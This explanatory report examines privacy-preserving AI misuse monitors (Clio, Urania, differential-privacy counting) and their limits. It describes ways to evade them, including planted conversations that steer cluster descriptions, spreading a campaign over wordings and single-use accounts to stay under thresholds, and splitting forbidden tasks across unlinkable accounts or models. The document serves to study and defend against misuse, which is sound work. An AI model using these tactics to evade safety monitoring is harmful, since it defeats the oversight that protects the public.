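For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London. Anthropic gave them the finished group descriptions, an account of the risks it wanted to guard against, and $1,000 in Claude credits. In two weeks they could not identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

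Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected by random sampling, fall into the same group, and pass automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, which the audit did not consider. They think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions. They cite Anthropic's September report as evidence that malicious users routinely do this. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges also support this claim.

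The best part of Anthropic's reply is the random sampling. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker could plant 49,000 copies so that about 49 were sampled. But the attacker couldn't raise the chance that the target's own conversation was sampled, which would still be one in 1,000. The number of sampled copies would also vary by about seven in either direction, so the existence of a group would no longer prove that the target was in it. This makes an attack on a particular person very unlikely to succeed, though someone who tried thousands of targets might expose a few.

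The audit is weaker evidence on this question. The specialists examined descriptions from studies in which presumably nobody had planted anything, so they could not have learned how the system would respond to an attack like CLIOPATRA.

### Urania

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system at Google that replaces Clio's informal protections with differential privacy. Kairouz, who co-wrote *CLIOPATRA*, also worked on *URANIA*.

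Urania begins with embeddings of model-written descriptions, as Clio does. It then finds cluster centres with a private version of k-means, which adds enough noise that no single conversation noticeably moves a centre. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to each cluster's size, and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.

Unlike Clio, Urania writes its descriptions from keywords. For a sample of conversations in each group, a model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another model then writes the group's description from those keywords, without access to the conversations. Even if planted instructions controlled which keywords the first model chose, each planted conversation could add at most five words from the list.

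The total privacy loss is the sum of three parts:

ε = ε_clustering + ε_size + ε_keywords.

The tests added another 1 for building the keyword list. The guarantee covers one conversation, not everything one user writes.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with Simple-Clio, their simplified version of Clio, on a public collection of chats. They measured how many of Simple-Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's output.

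| Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keywords | Total, with 1 for group sizes and 1 for the keyword list | Simple-Clio's topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No guarantee | 91 percent |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72 percent |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46 percent |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 percent |

Most of this loss comes from the clustering. With more noise, many central points landed far from any conversation, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The noise added to each group's size matters much less, because it rarely exceeds five conversations at an epsilon of 1.

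When a model compared descriptions from Urania and Simple-Clio, it picked Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time. That result is unconvincing, because a separate rating gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5, and Urania's descriptions could be badly off topic. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list.

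Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, using the possible diseases as Urania's keyword list. With Claude models, 48 percent of the attacker's answers were correct at an epsilon of 25 and 65 percent at an epsilon of 50, compared with 100 percent against Clio. Both epsilons are so high that they formally guarantee almost no privacy, but the noise still made the attacker's answers much less reliable.

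Urania performs much better on large datasets. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) applied it to 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini to create or edit images. The paper reports a total epsilon of at most 0.04 per conversation, far stricter than any setting in the 2025 tests. Someone with 20 conversations would still have an epsilon of at most 0.8.

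Despite the strict setting, Urania produced about 800 groups, some with titles as specific as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing". The groups averaged around 2,500 conversations, so they could tolerate much more noise than small ones. Selecting conversations at random also helped protect privacy, because any given conversation might not have been in the study. For extra protection, Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped every group with fewer than 50 conversations.

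### Looking for campaigns with these systems

Random sampling protects users but leaves out most of a campaign's conversations. If the invented campaign's 500 accounts each held one conversation a day, a sample of one million from the day's 100 million conversations would include about five of the campaign's. With a minimum group size of 50, Clio would discard those five.

Filtering would work much better than sampling. If 90 percent of the campaign's prompts passed the first filter, nearly all of its 500 accounts would appear among the million remaining prompts. Describing each one separately would cost less than $500 a day. The campaign could then easily reach the minimum size, as long as the model described its prompts in similar terms. Anthropic keeps Clio's number of groups secret because an operator could use that number to estimate how small a campaign must be to avoid forming its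 own group.

Filtering doesn't help with campaigns that have only a few accounts. The orthopoxvirus case involved a single account, so any minimum number of accounts above one would have excluded it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when that behaviour is very dangerous. Anthropic turns off the minimum for safety work, which solves part of this problem but gives up the privacy protection that the minimum provides.

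Urania's keyword list poses a different problem, because it may not cover what is new in a campaign. In one version, models suggest keywords from the conversations, and the program keeps those that enough conversations share. With an epsilon of 1 and the earlier δ of one in a billion, a keyword's noisy count would have to exceed 101. The invented campaign could pass that threshold. But a model then cuts several thousand keywords to about 200, favouring the most common, so a term that only 500 accounts use would almost certainly disappear.

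A safety team could write its own list of keywords for known dangers without reducing anyone's privacy, because the list would not depend on users' conversations. The list would help with familiar kinds of fraud or hacking, but the team would lose the main advantage of a language model, which is finding misuse that nobody expected.

Operators can also try to mislead the models. In one version of *CLIOPATRA*, planted instructions made the groups look like harmless requests to write academic papers. An operator might give a campaign an innocent title in the same way, although Annamalai and colleagues did not test this. Differential privacy would not prevent the deception, because it does not make descriptions accurate. Sketches whose labels are hashes don't have this weakness, because a program that computes a hash does not follow instructions in the text.

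Both systems work in batches, so the provider has to keep the conversations until the next run. It could instead describe each conversation immediately and delete the text, but the descriptions would reveal far more than a hash or a cluster number. When Annamalai and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku, the small model in the original Clio, 49 percent of its descriptions of the medical chats included the disease. An intruder who copied such descriptions together with account numbers would learn a great deal about individual users.

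Analysing traffic in batches also delays detection. A weekly run could have revealed Alibaba's campaign, which lasted from May to July, before most of it had happened, but would be too slow to stop a hacking attack that ends within hours. Running Clio every hour would shorten the delay, but each batch would contain fewer of a campaign's accounts, so more campaigns would fall below the minimum size. Some experimental monitors group requests as they arrive. Liu and colleagues call doing this with a formal privacy guarantee an open problem, because the system would have to update its groups and keywords continually without using up its privacy budget.

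## How many accounts a private monitor can notice

Differential privacy hides a single account but not a large group, so a private monitor can reliably detect only campaigns above a certain size. The privacy guarantee sets a minimum size whatever algorithm the provider uses, but for many items, ordinary variation in harmless traffic makes the minimum much higher.

### The limit set by the guarantee

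Let P₀ be the chance that the monitor raises an alarm about an item on an ordinary day, and P₁ the chance on the same day with k campaign accounts added. If the monitor protects each account with a privacy of ε, adding one account can multiply the chance of an alarm by at most e^ε. A second account can multiply it by e^ε again, and so on, so

P₁ ≤ e^(kε) · P₀.

The campaign therefore needs at least ln(P₁/P₀)/ε accounts. Researchers call this property group privacy, and *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (2024) notes that protection weakens as the group grows.

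Suppose the invented provider checks a million items a day and accepts a 1 percent chance of any false alarm that day. Each item can then have at most a one in 100 million chance of raising a false alarm. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a campaign, ln(P₁/P₀) is about 18.3, so the campaign must have at least 19 accounts at an epsilon of 1, and at least 184 at an epsilon of 0.1. Including the allowance δ at its earlier value of one in a billion hardly changes these minimums, which become 19 and 177.

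A single account can raise the chance of an alarm from one in 100 million to at most 2.7 in 100 million. To detect it 90 percent of the time, the provider would need an epsilon of 18.3, at which a reader's odds that a suspicion about any user is true could grow 90-million-fold. No algorithm can avoid this limit. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* lists hiding small groups as a fairness problem, because the groups may be minorities that the statistics should include.

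Accepting more false alarms does little to lower the minimum number of accounts a monitor can notice, because that minimum depends on the logarithm of the false alarm rate. If staff could review ten false alarms a day, a thousand times as many as before, the minimum at an epsilon of 1 would fall only from 19 accounts to 12.

### How close real noise comes to the limit

The simplest private monitor counts the accounts behind each item and adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε. This noise exceeds a value t with probability ½e^(−εt). At an epsilon of 1, the provider must set the threshold 17.7 accounts above the item's usual count to keep false alarms to one in 100 million. To keep the chance that negative noise hides a campaign to 10 percent, the campaign must raise the count another 1.6 accounts above the threshold, for a total of 19.3 accounts above the usual count, or 20 when rounded up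 to whole accounts.

This is the best possible result at an epsilon of 1. The guarantee also limits how fast the chance of *no* alarm can fall as accounts join, and including that limit raises the theoretical minimum from 19 to 20 accounts.

Twenty accounts are enough only if each account may add to a single item. If each may add to up to 20 items, the monitor must add more noise, which raises the number of accounts needed to about 390.

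Gaussian noise works better for the 20 items, as it did for Count-Min, although *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that it never satisfies the version of the definition without δ. Detection depends on the number of campaign accounts divided by the standard deviation of the noise, σ. For the error rates above, that ratio has to be about 6.9. With 20 items per account and an epsilon of 1, σ is about 29, so a campaign has to have about 200 accounts to be detected.

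The provider can do better still if it publishes only the first item to pass the threshold instead of all million counts. The sparse vector technique, a standard method for this, adds noise to the threshold and to each comparison. One account raises any single count by at most one, so the noise doesn't have to grow with the number of items the account touches. But each alarm uses up the privacy budget, and the provider must allocate more to continue.

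| Method, at an epsilon of 1 | Accounts needed, one item per account | Accounts needed, up to 20 items per account |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise on every count | 20 | about 390 |
| Gaussian noise on every count | 45 | 200 |
| Publishing only the first item above the threshold | about 80 | about 80 |

All these figures are for a provider that holds the true counts. If users' own software added the noise instead, a campaign would need tens of thousands of accounts to be noticeable.

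### Natural variation

The calculation so far assumes that the same number of harmless accounts send an item every day. If each harmless account instead decides independently whether to send the item, the daily number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. For an item that 10,000 harmless accounts send on an average day, the number varies by about 100 from day to day.

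When the average is large, the Poisson distribution is close to the normal distribution, so the same factor of 6.9 applies. Even without privacy noise, a campaign would need about 690 accounts to stand out from the 10,000. If the item had 100 usual accounts, the campaign would need about 70. The normal approximation slightly underestimates the number needed for such a small average, and the exact Poisson calculation gives about 75.

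Privacy noise and natural variation are independent, so their variances add. With n usual accounts, the campaign needs about

6.9 √(n + σ²)

accounts. This table uses Gaussian noise and allows each account up to 20 items.

| Usual accounts per day | Accounts needed without privacy noise | At an epsilon of 1 | At an epsilon of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 210 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 690 | 720 | 2,100 |
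| 1,000,000 | 6,900 | 6,900 | 7,200 |

At an epsilon of 1, natural variation is larger than the noise added for privacy for every item that usually has more than about 840 accounts. A provider that gave up differential privacy to catch more campaigns would therefore gain almost nothing on its popular items.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) derives a similar square-root law for groups of accounts. On a service with 100,000 accounts, where 0.25 percent of ordinary users ask the kind of question the campaign asks, about 14 campaign accounts could go undetected for twelve weeks. By the same formula, about 440 could go undetected at the invented provider. The number of accounts an operator can hide grows with the size of the service, but more slowly.

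### Why real traffic varies more

Homework, software updates and news stories lead many real users to send the same item at once, so their decisions aren't independent. Demand also changes with the weekday. If the underlying demand for an item that 10,000 accounts usually send varies by 5 percent from day to day, the standard deviation rises from 100 to about 510, and a campaign needs about 3,500 accounts to be noticed.

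Khilar tested how much coordination between ordinary users affects false alarms, using about a million messages from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The monitor scored groups of accounts whose questions were unusually alike. Khilar set thresholds on early weeks for a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but they raised alarms in 12 percent of later weeks that contained no campaign. Estimating the normal range by shuffling individual accounts failed too, because shuffling removes the coordination that causes the false alarms. Comparing each week with whole past weeks worked better, but the false alarm rate was still almost 2 percent in a later test on 17 new weeks.

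The amount of coordination also changed. Khilar measured how strongly ordinary accounts moved together, as a ratio to shuffled data, so a value of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio was 1.14 in the first period and 2.22 in the second. A threshold that suits one period may therefore be wrong for the next, and only the provider can measure its own traffic.

An operator who starts a campaign early can also influence a threshold learned from past traffic. If the provider sets the threshold at the level that only 1 percent of past weeks exceeded, a campaign that was already active in more than 1 percent of those weeks can raise it. For a threshold of one in 100 million, one day of campaign traffic on a single item could be enough.

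Some harmless surges may look exactly like a campaign. Khilar proves that if such a surge appears with probability π, and the monitor's false alarm rate is α, then the monitor detects the campaign with a probability of at most

α/π.

Suppose a harmless surge of 500 accounts hits a particular item once in ten years, or about one day in 3,650. If α is one in 100 million, the monitor could detect a campaign that looks identical at most 0.004 percent of the time. This limits detection far more than the privacy guarantee does, and adding up counts more precisely would not raise the limit.

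The provider has to find a feature that distinguishes the campaign from the surge. Counting only accounts opened in the past week might help. If 1 percent of an item's 10,000 harmless accounts are that new, the usual count falls to 100, and the campaign needs 210 accounts to be noticed instead of 720. An operator can get around this by letting accounts age before using them, which delays the campaign and may mean paying subscription fees.

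### The 500-account campaign

How easily a monitor can notice the invented campaign depends on how the operator distributes the wordings. If each of the 500 accounts chooses at random among ten wordings for each of its 20 daily prompts, each wording comes from about 440 accounts. If the operator gives each account a single wording, each wording comes from only 50 accounts. A careful operator would give each account a single wording, so the table is based on that case.

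The table gives the chance of at least one correct alarm, assuming Gaussian noise at an epsilon of 1 per day, up to 20 items per account, and Poisson traffic. For periods longer than a day, the monitor adds up the noisy daily counts.

| What the campaign does | Items with 100 usual accounts | Items with 10,000 usual accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one item for one day | almost 100 percent | 21 percent |
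| Sends ten items for one day | 0.03 percent | almost zero |
| Sends one item every day for a week | almost 100 percent | almost 100 percent |
| Sends ten items every day for a week | 64 percent | almost zero |
| Sends ten items every day for 30 days | almost 100 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Sends one item for 30 days, using each account on only one day | 0.4 percent | almost zero |

Spreading the campaign across ten wordings is enough to hide it for a day, even among rare items. Watching for longer helps against accounts that return every day, because the campaign's total grows in proportion to the number of days, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. It doesn't help much against an operator who uses each account only once.

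The monitor gets this benefit only if it counts returning accounts again each day. If it counted each account once per week instead, the campaign would still contribute 500 accounts, but the number of harmless accounts would grow through the week. The calculation also assumes that each day's variation is independent of the next day's, but a news story can raise an item's count all week.

The longer windows also weaken privacy, because the daily epsilons add up. If the provider wants an epsilon of 1 to cover the whole week, each daily count needs √7 times as much Gaussian noise, and adding seven counts multiplies the noise by √7 again. The noise and the campaign's total then both grow sevenfold, so the 64 percent chance in the table would fall below 0.1 percent.

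Many of the campaigns Anthropic has reported were much larger than this one. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used over 3,500 accounts with a shared instruction, so a count of that instruction could have revealed the campaign even at an epsilon of 0.1, if few harmless accounts used the same instruction. Zhipu's 273 accounts would have been detectable at an epsilon of 1 only if they shared an item that few harmless accounts used. Moonshot's relay had 5,380 accounts, but it passed on its own customers' requests, which may have had no wording in common. Khilar points out that if a relay's traffic has the same statistical pattern as ordinary traffic, no monitor that looks only at the requests can separate the two. Counts also can't detect a task split into dissimilar parts.

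### Protecting only some people

Privacy noise hides a campaign's accounts just as much as it hides everyone else's, so some researchers have proposed guarantees that protect only part of the population. Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would have limited benefits for this provider. At an epsilon of 1, removing the noise would cut the number of accounts needed for detection from 210 to 70 for an item that usually has 100 accounts, but only from 720 to 690 for one that usually has 10,000.

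*Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) divides a population into protected people and targets, such as terrorists or carriers of a disease. An agency doesn't know at first who the targets are, but it can investigate a limited number of people to find out. Differential privacy covers each protected person's contacts, but targets get no such guarantee.

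The program starts with a known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any new targets. When it has no one left to investigate in this group, it scores everyone else by closeness to the known targets, adds Laplace noise to the scores, and investigates people in the resulting order until it finds a target in another group. The agency publishes only the confirmed targets.

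The noise protects innocent people who connect two targets. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of a patient with a stigmatised disease who has talked to a small-town doctor and to an uncle who specialises in that disease. If police arrest the doctor and the uncle for fraud, neighbours may wonder what connected them and guess the patient's illness. At an AI provider, the contacts could be shared payment cards or network addresses, and the published results could be bans.

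The privacy loss is (g − 1)ε, where g is the number of separate groups of targets that the search finds. It doesn't grow with the number of people investigated. Kearns and colleagues tested the search on a network of 235,710 film actors with simulated targets. At an ε of 0.05 per new group, the total factor e^((g − 1)ε) stayed below 2. The private search found nearly as many targets as an ordinary one when most targets belonged to one large group, but the difference was larger when they formed several groups.

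This guarantee limits only what the published list reveals, so an agency that investigated everybody would still satisfy it. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the investigations themselves an intrusion and describing their method as a trade-off between the two kinds of privacy. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Pacific Standard that collecting the data and investigating people add up to "a lot of intrusion", and that governments should have to justify such actions publicly.

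The model also assumes that investigations are always right and that nobody notices them. But a provider that has deleted the prompts has little left to investigate, and a wrongly banned customer will notice. Whoever defines a target decides who loses protection, and the proof would still hold if a government defined targets to include dissidents.

Kearns and colleagues left open how to protect people when their status depends on the private data itself, as it does when a provider judges accounts by their prompts. Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, propose an answer for anomalies, which are records unlike most others. They first show why ordinary differential privacy fails here. If adding one record changes the correct answer from "no" to "yes", any private program must be wrong in at least one of the two cases with a probability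 of at least

1/(1 + e^ε).

That is 27 percent at an epsilon of 1 and 47.5 percent at 0.1, which is little better than tossing a coin.

An alternative, *sensitive privacy*, fully protects every record that is normal or would become normal if a set number of records were added or removed. A record that would need more changes than that to become normal gets weaker protection, and the more changes it would need, the more the program may reveal about it. In the main example, a record is an anomaly if at most β records, including itself, lie within a certain distance of it.

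Asif and colleagues tested sensitive privacy on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 103 were anomalies by their definition. At an epsilon of 0.1, their best program with ordinary differential privacy recognised 52.5 percent of the anomalies, while the one with sensitive privacy recognised 99.7 percent. The two did equally well on normal transactions. Results were weaker on a medical dataset of 3,772 records, where only 31 percent of the records that the sensitive privacy program flagged were anomalies.

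For an AI provider, the main objection to the standard definition is that most unusual people are harmless. Someone who asks about a very rare disease, or writes in a language with few speakers, could lose protection for that reason alone. But 500 campaign accounts with near-identical prompts would be protected if β were below 500, because each would have enough neighbours to count as normal.

The method works with other definitions of an anomaly, so a provider could apply it to groups of new accounts that suddenly send the same item. Whoever wrote the definition would then decide who was protected. Users could not check whether they were protected, because that would depend on what everyone else sent that day.

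A fixed rule would be easier to check. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (2017) uses a policy that marks each record as sensitive or not and protects only the sensitive ones. But if a provider published every record except the sensitive ones, a person's absence would reveal that they were on the protected list. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) calls this an exclusion attack. The usual remedy is to withhold some of the other records at random, so that an absence doesn't prove someone is on the list. The provider would still have to decide whose records to mark, and an operator would have a strong incentive to make its accounts resemble protected ones.

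## What no monitor can see when a task is split into unlike parts

Counting cannot detect a campaign whose requests are all different. Suppose an operator needs four pieces of ordinary-looking code and requests each one from a different account. If 100 other accounts ask for each piece on a typical day, the operator's request raises its count from about 100 to 101, well within normal variation. A classifier would not flag the requests either, because the other accounts make the same ones for legitimate reasons.

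The four requests form a campaign only because one person receives all four answers and puts them together, out of the provider's sight.

### Harmless answers, harmful combinations

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) described "mosaic prompts", in which someone who knows how the parts of a task fit together asks for each in a separate conversation. They argued that no filter on individual answers is guaranteed to prevent this unless it severely limits the model. They proposed treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users.

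*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured how much harmful information a model's harmless answers can leak. It used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and compared a small model's confidence in the right answer before and after it consulted a larger model on harmless sub-questions. In one comparison on the biology questions, asking sub-questions leaked about twice as much as a standard jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules), and a safety filter flagged it less often.

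They also proved that any defence that limits this leakage limits how useful the model can be to honest users. Their example defence withholds answers at random, so if it withholds half of them, an honest user with the same question gets half the benefit. The leakage adds up over questions much as epsilons add up over days. If the answers are independent, a provider has to answer about a tenth as often to keep the same total limit for ten questions as for one.

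An attacker can send the parts of a task to different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that rarely refuses. On 300 tasks that called for code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43 percent of the time, while neither managed more than about 3 percent alone. Mixtral, another weak model, gained much less, going from 25 percent alone to 31 percent with help. GPT-4 judged the results, and all these models are now old. But the finding matters for monitoring because even a provider that linked every account correctly might hold only the harmless part of the task.

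### Two worlds with the same traffic

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, 2026) analyses what a monitor can achieve against such a task. It distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A *linkable group* contains the requests that the provider can connect to each other through the account, timing or anything else it records. An *access coalition* contains the requests whose answers reach the same person or group.

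An operator with four unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over four linkable groups. But in Anthropic's orthopoxvirus case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared one account, so a single linkable group probably contained a dozen coalitions.

The central proof compares two imaginary worlds. In both, three accounts request parts A, B and C, which together complete a forbidden task. In one world the same person controls all three accounts, while in the other they belong to three strangers who each need one part for their own work. The requests have the same words, accounts, times and order in both worlds.

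If the same monitor runs in both worlds with the same random numbers, it makes the same decision on the first request, because that request is the same in both. The history before the second request is then also the same, so the monitor makes the same decision again, and so on. If it blocks a part to stop the operator, it also blocks a stranger. If it allows all three parts for the strangers, the operator completes the task.

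This result also applies to sketches, because a program computes a sketch from the traffic. The same traffic produces the same table, and the privacy noise doesn't depend on who combines the answers. Sun and colleagues prove that the result also holds for embeddings, classifier scores, summaries, the model's draft answers and its internal activity. These may show more clearly what a request is for, but they can't show where the answer goes.

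A provider would have this problem even if it kept every prompt. The stored prompts would help only if outside evidence turned up, such as a seized laptop that held all three answers. Investigators could then look up which accounts had requested them.

The proof applies to an operator who leaves no clue connecting the accounts. Four matching requests within the same minute would be such a clue, and a monitor could use it under the theory.

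### The price of stopping a split task

A provider that can't tell which request is the operator's can still block some requests, but it will also refuse harmless users. Suppose 10 harmless users ask for part A, 40 for part B and 200 for part C. The operator needs all three parts, so blocking everyone who asks for A stops the task and refuses 10 harmless users. If the provider is willing to refuse only two harmless users on average, it can block all requests for A one time in five, and the task succeeds the other four times. No rule does better if the operator's request for A is equally likely to be any of the 11.

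With several tasks, the provider finds the part of each task that has the fewest harmless requests and adds up those numbers. The sum is D. B is the average number of harmless requests that the provider is willing to block. If the operator requests each part once, the lowest attack success that any monitor can achieve is

max(0, 1 − B/D).

This is the success rate for the task the provider protects least well. The formula already assumes an ideal monitor, with unlimited memory and exact knowledge of which part each request supplies.

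Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 programming tasks with 365 parts, and to 11,393 harmless requests for those same parts. D was 1,998, so a monitor would have to block 17.5 percent of the harmless requests to stop every task. If it blocks only 1 percent, B is about 114, and the lowest possible attack success rate is 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94 percent.

A provider that cared only about the average could focus on the tasks that take the fewest refusals to stop. Even then, 114 refusals could stop only about 11 of the 91 tasks, because each part had at least ten harmless requests.

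Whether 17.5 percent is too high depends on the danger. The figure covers only people who ask for the same parts, and they may be a tiny share of all users. In one of the simulated traffic mixtures, a monitor could stop every attack by blocking a quarter of the harmless requests for these parts, or 0.0155 percent of all harmless traffic. At the invented provider, that would be 155,000 prompts a day. Sun and colleagues reject measuring blocked requests as a share of all harmless traffic, because it makes a monitor that blocks many harmless requests look as if it blocks few.

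For most fraud, their objection seems right. For a pandemic virus, a provider might accept that drawback, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. But to block the right parts, the provider needs a list of dangerous tasks and the parts they require. Such a list would itself be dangerous, and it would not cover tasks nobody had thought of.

### When harmless users are regulars

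A provider that recognises its harmless users can block misuse while turning away far fewer of them. Suppose the same engineering firms request part A every week. An operator's new account stands out among them, so the provider can block it and keep serving the firms.

In this favourable case, the ideal monitor stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8 percent of harmless requests. When every harmless user also arrived through a new account, it had to block 17.5 percent. Sun and colleagues generated hundreds of random arrangements between these extremes. A simple rule against newcomers, limited to refusing 1 percent of harmless requests, typically let 80 percent of attacks succeed, although the figure ranged from 36 to 91 percent in nine out of ten arrangements.

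Repeated attempts undo most of the benefit. At the same 1 percent limit, the attack success rate in the favourable case rises from zero with one attempt to 37 percent with two and 92 percent with sixteen.

The rule also disadvantages honest newcomers. A student or a new company would be refused requests that an established customer would be granted.

### Ten policies on the same tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, which were allowed to block at most 1 percent of harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. One used no defence, and another was unrealistically given the exact part each request supplied. These are the results on the main test set, with one attempt per part.

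| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests for the same parts that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 percent | none |
| Classifier that looks for word patterns in one request | 94.6 percent | 1.3 percent, over the limit |
| Language model that reads a running summary and the new request | 97.6 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Language model that reads earlier requests and descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4 percent | 1.4 percent, over the limit |
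| Program that matches requests to known parts and tallies them | 93.9 percent | 1.4 percent, over the limit |
| Four other monitors | 100 percent | none |
| Exact knowledge of the parts, with one record for all accounts | 0 percent | 22.3 percent, over the limit |

Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded its budget. The policy with exact knowledge stopped them by treating all users as one person, so it also refused many strangers whose requests happened to complete a task together. When it kept a separate record for each account, it refused no one and so stopped no attacks, because no account held more than one part of a task.

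One of the four monitors that blocked nothing was adapted from the cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues built for attacks whose parts share recognisable traces.

The monitors mostly identified what the requests were for. Five of the eight scoring methods ranked a request for a relevant part above an unrelated request at least 96 percent of the time. But all eight performed at about chance when comparing the operator's request with a harmless one for the same part.

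If a monitor had information about who would combine the answers, it could link the requests and stop every attack without blocking any harmless request. Partial success is much easier when one conversation contains the whole split task. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors judging an AI agent's actions could rank such a conversation above a harmless one about 95 percent of the time, though they were poor at identifying when the harm began.

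### How ordinary the parts really are

These results depend on the operator's requests looking like everyone else's. Sun and colleagues built that assumption into the experiment by rotating which of the matching requests counted as the operator's. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the parts are indistinguishable from other people's requests, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

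The selection of tasks also favoured the operator. Only 262 of 491 programming tasks could be split into parts that worked and fitted together with one try per part. The main analysis used the 91 for which every part had at least ten harmless equivalents. Models wrote those equivalents, so a missing one may mean only that the model failed to produce it. But some parts of real tasks probably have very few ordinary uses, so blocking them would disrupt little ordinary work. Such parts seem more likely in specialised biology than in programming.

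In the experiment, the software that produced the harmless requests accidentally began each one with the same 162 characters. Until Sun and colleagues removed that text, five of the eight scoring methods separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly. An operator's software might leave a similar mark that gives its requests away.

Khilar found that imitating ordinary users was difficult too. A language model rewrote mathematics problems in the style of real chat messages, but a classifier could still tell the rewrites from real messages with an accuracy score of 0.97 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 7.9 percent of the rewrites passed as real messages. The language model was very small, however, and current ones would surely do better.

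In Khilar's distillation tests, every campaign that evaded all the detectors gave the student model at most 42 percent of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. An operator who needs four particular answers, rather than thousands of varied ones, may not lose anything by evading detection.

Nobody has published a measurement of how common the parts of dangerous tasks are in real traffic. A provider could measure this roughly by using the sketches described earlier to estimate, for each known part, how many different accounts request it on a normal day and how many of those accounts are new. A part that only three accounts request a day would be a good one to restrict, unlike a part that 30,000 request.

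### Evidence from outside the traffic

To do better, the provider has to learn something that the requests don't contain, or make unconnected accounts harder to get. Either way, users give up some privacy, money or convenience.

Khilar proposes an experiment in which the provider slows a suspected group of accounts at random times and checks whether other accounts take over the work. Unrelated users have no reason to do that, so their traffic would no longer look the same as a coordinated group's. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. But it also flagged 82 to 98 percent of harmless teams whose software switches accounts automatically. A test with 12 weekly periods takes about three months, and it provides no information about an account that sends one request and never returns.

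Verifying identity is more direct. *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that Anthropic is introducing for a few uses. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. If each person could have only one account, splitting a task across four accounts would take four people or four people's documents. The two-worlds proof would still apply to four real people who share their answers.

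Persona, an outside company, holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic can view them, for example when it reviews an appeal, and the law may require their disclosure. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the system also makes a template of the user's facial geometry. Discord, a chat service, chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed that decision after users objected. Identity checks also make any later leak worse, because they tie an account's records to a verified name.

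A fee for each new account works better against large campaigns than small ones. At an assumed $20 per account, the invented campaign's 500 accounts would cost $10,000, and replacing them after a ban would cost another $10,000. Four accounts for a split task would cost only $80. A fee also shuts out some people who can't afford it, and payments usually identify the payer. Usage limits have a similar weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI set theirs per organisation, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), so the limits don't restrain an operator who can easily register as several.

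Providers can also require approval for sensitive uses. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through its Daybreak Trusted Access programme. Approved users get fewer refusals for authorised defensive work, and everyone else gets the standard safeguards. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, but the higher tier is generally open only to organisations. Customers may not resell the access or use it to serve outsiders.

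Approving professionals brings a provider closer to the favourable case, because the provider can then recognise them and refuse specialised requests from strangers without getting in the way of the professionals' work. This does not help with parts of a task that anyone might need, such as routine web code.

Applicants may have to tell OpenAI about their organisation, its security capabilities and the work they plan to do. Approval does not include zero data retention, and organisations that have both must set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* explains that this system looks for patterns across related interactions without giving staff access to the content. It could therefore help detect a task split over several sessions, but presumably not one split over accounts that nobody knows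 are related.

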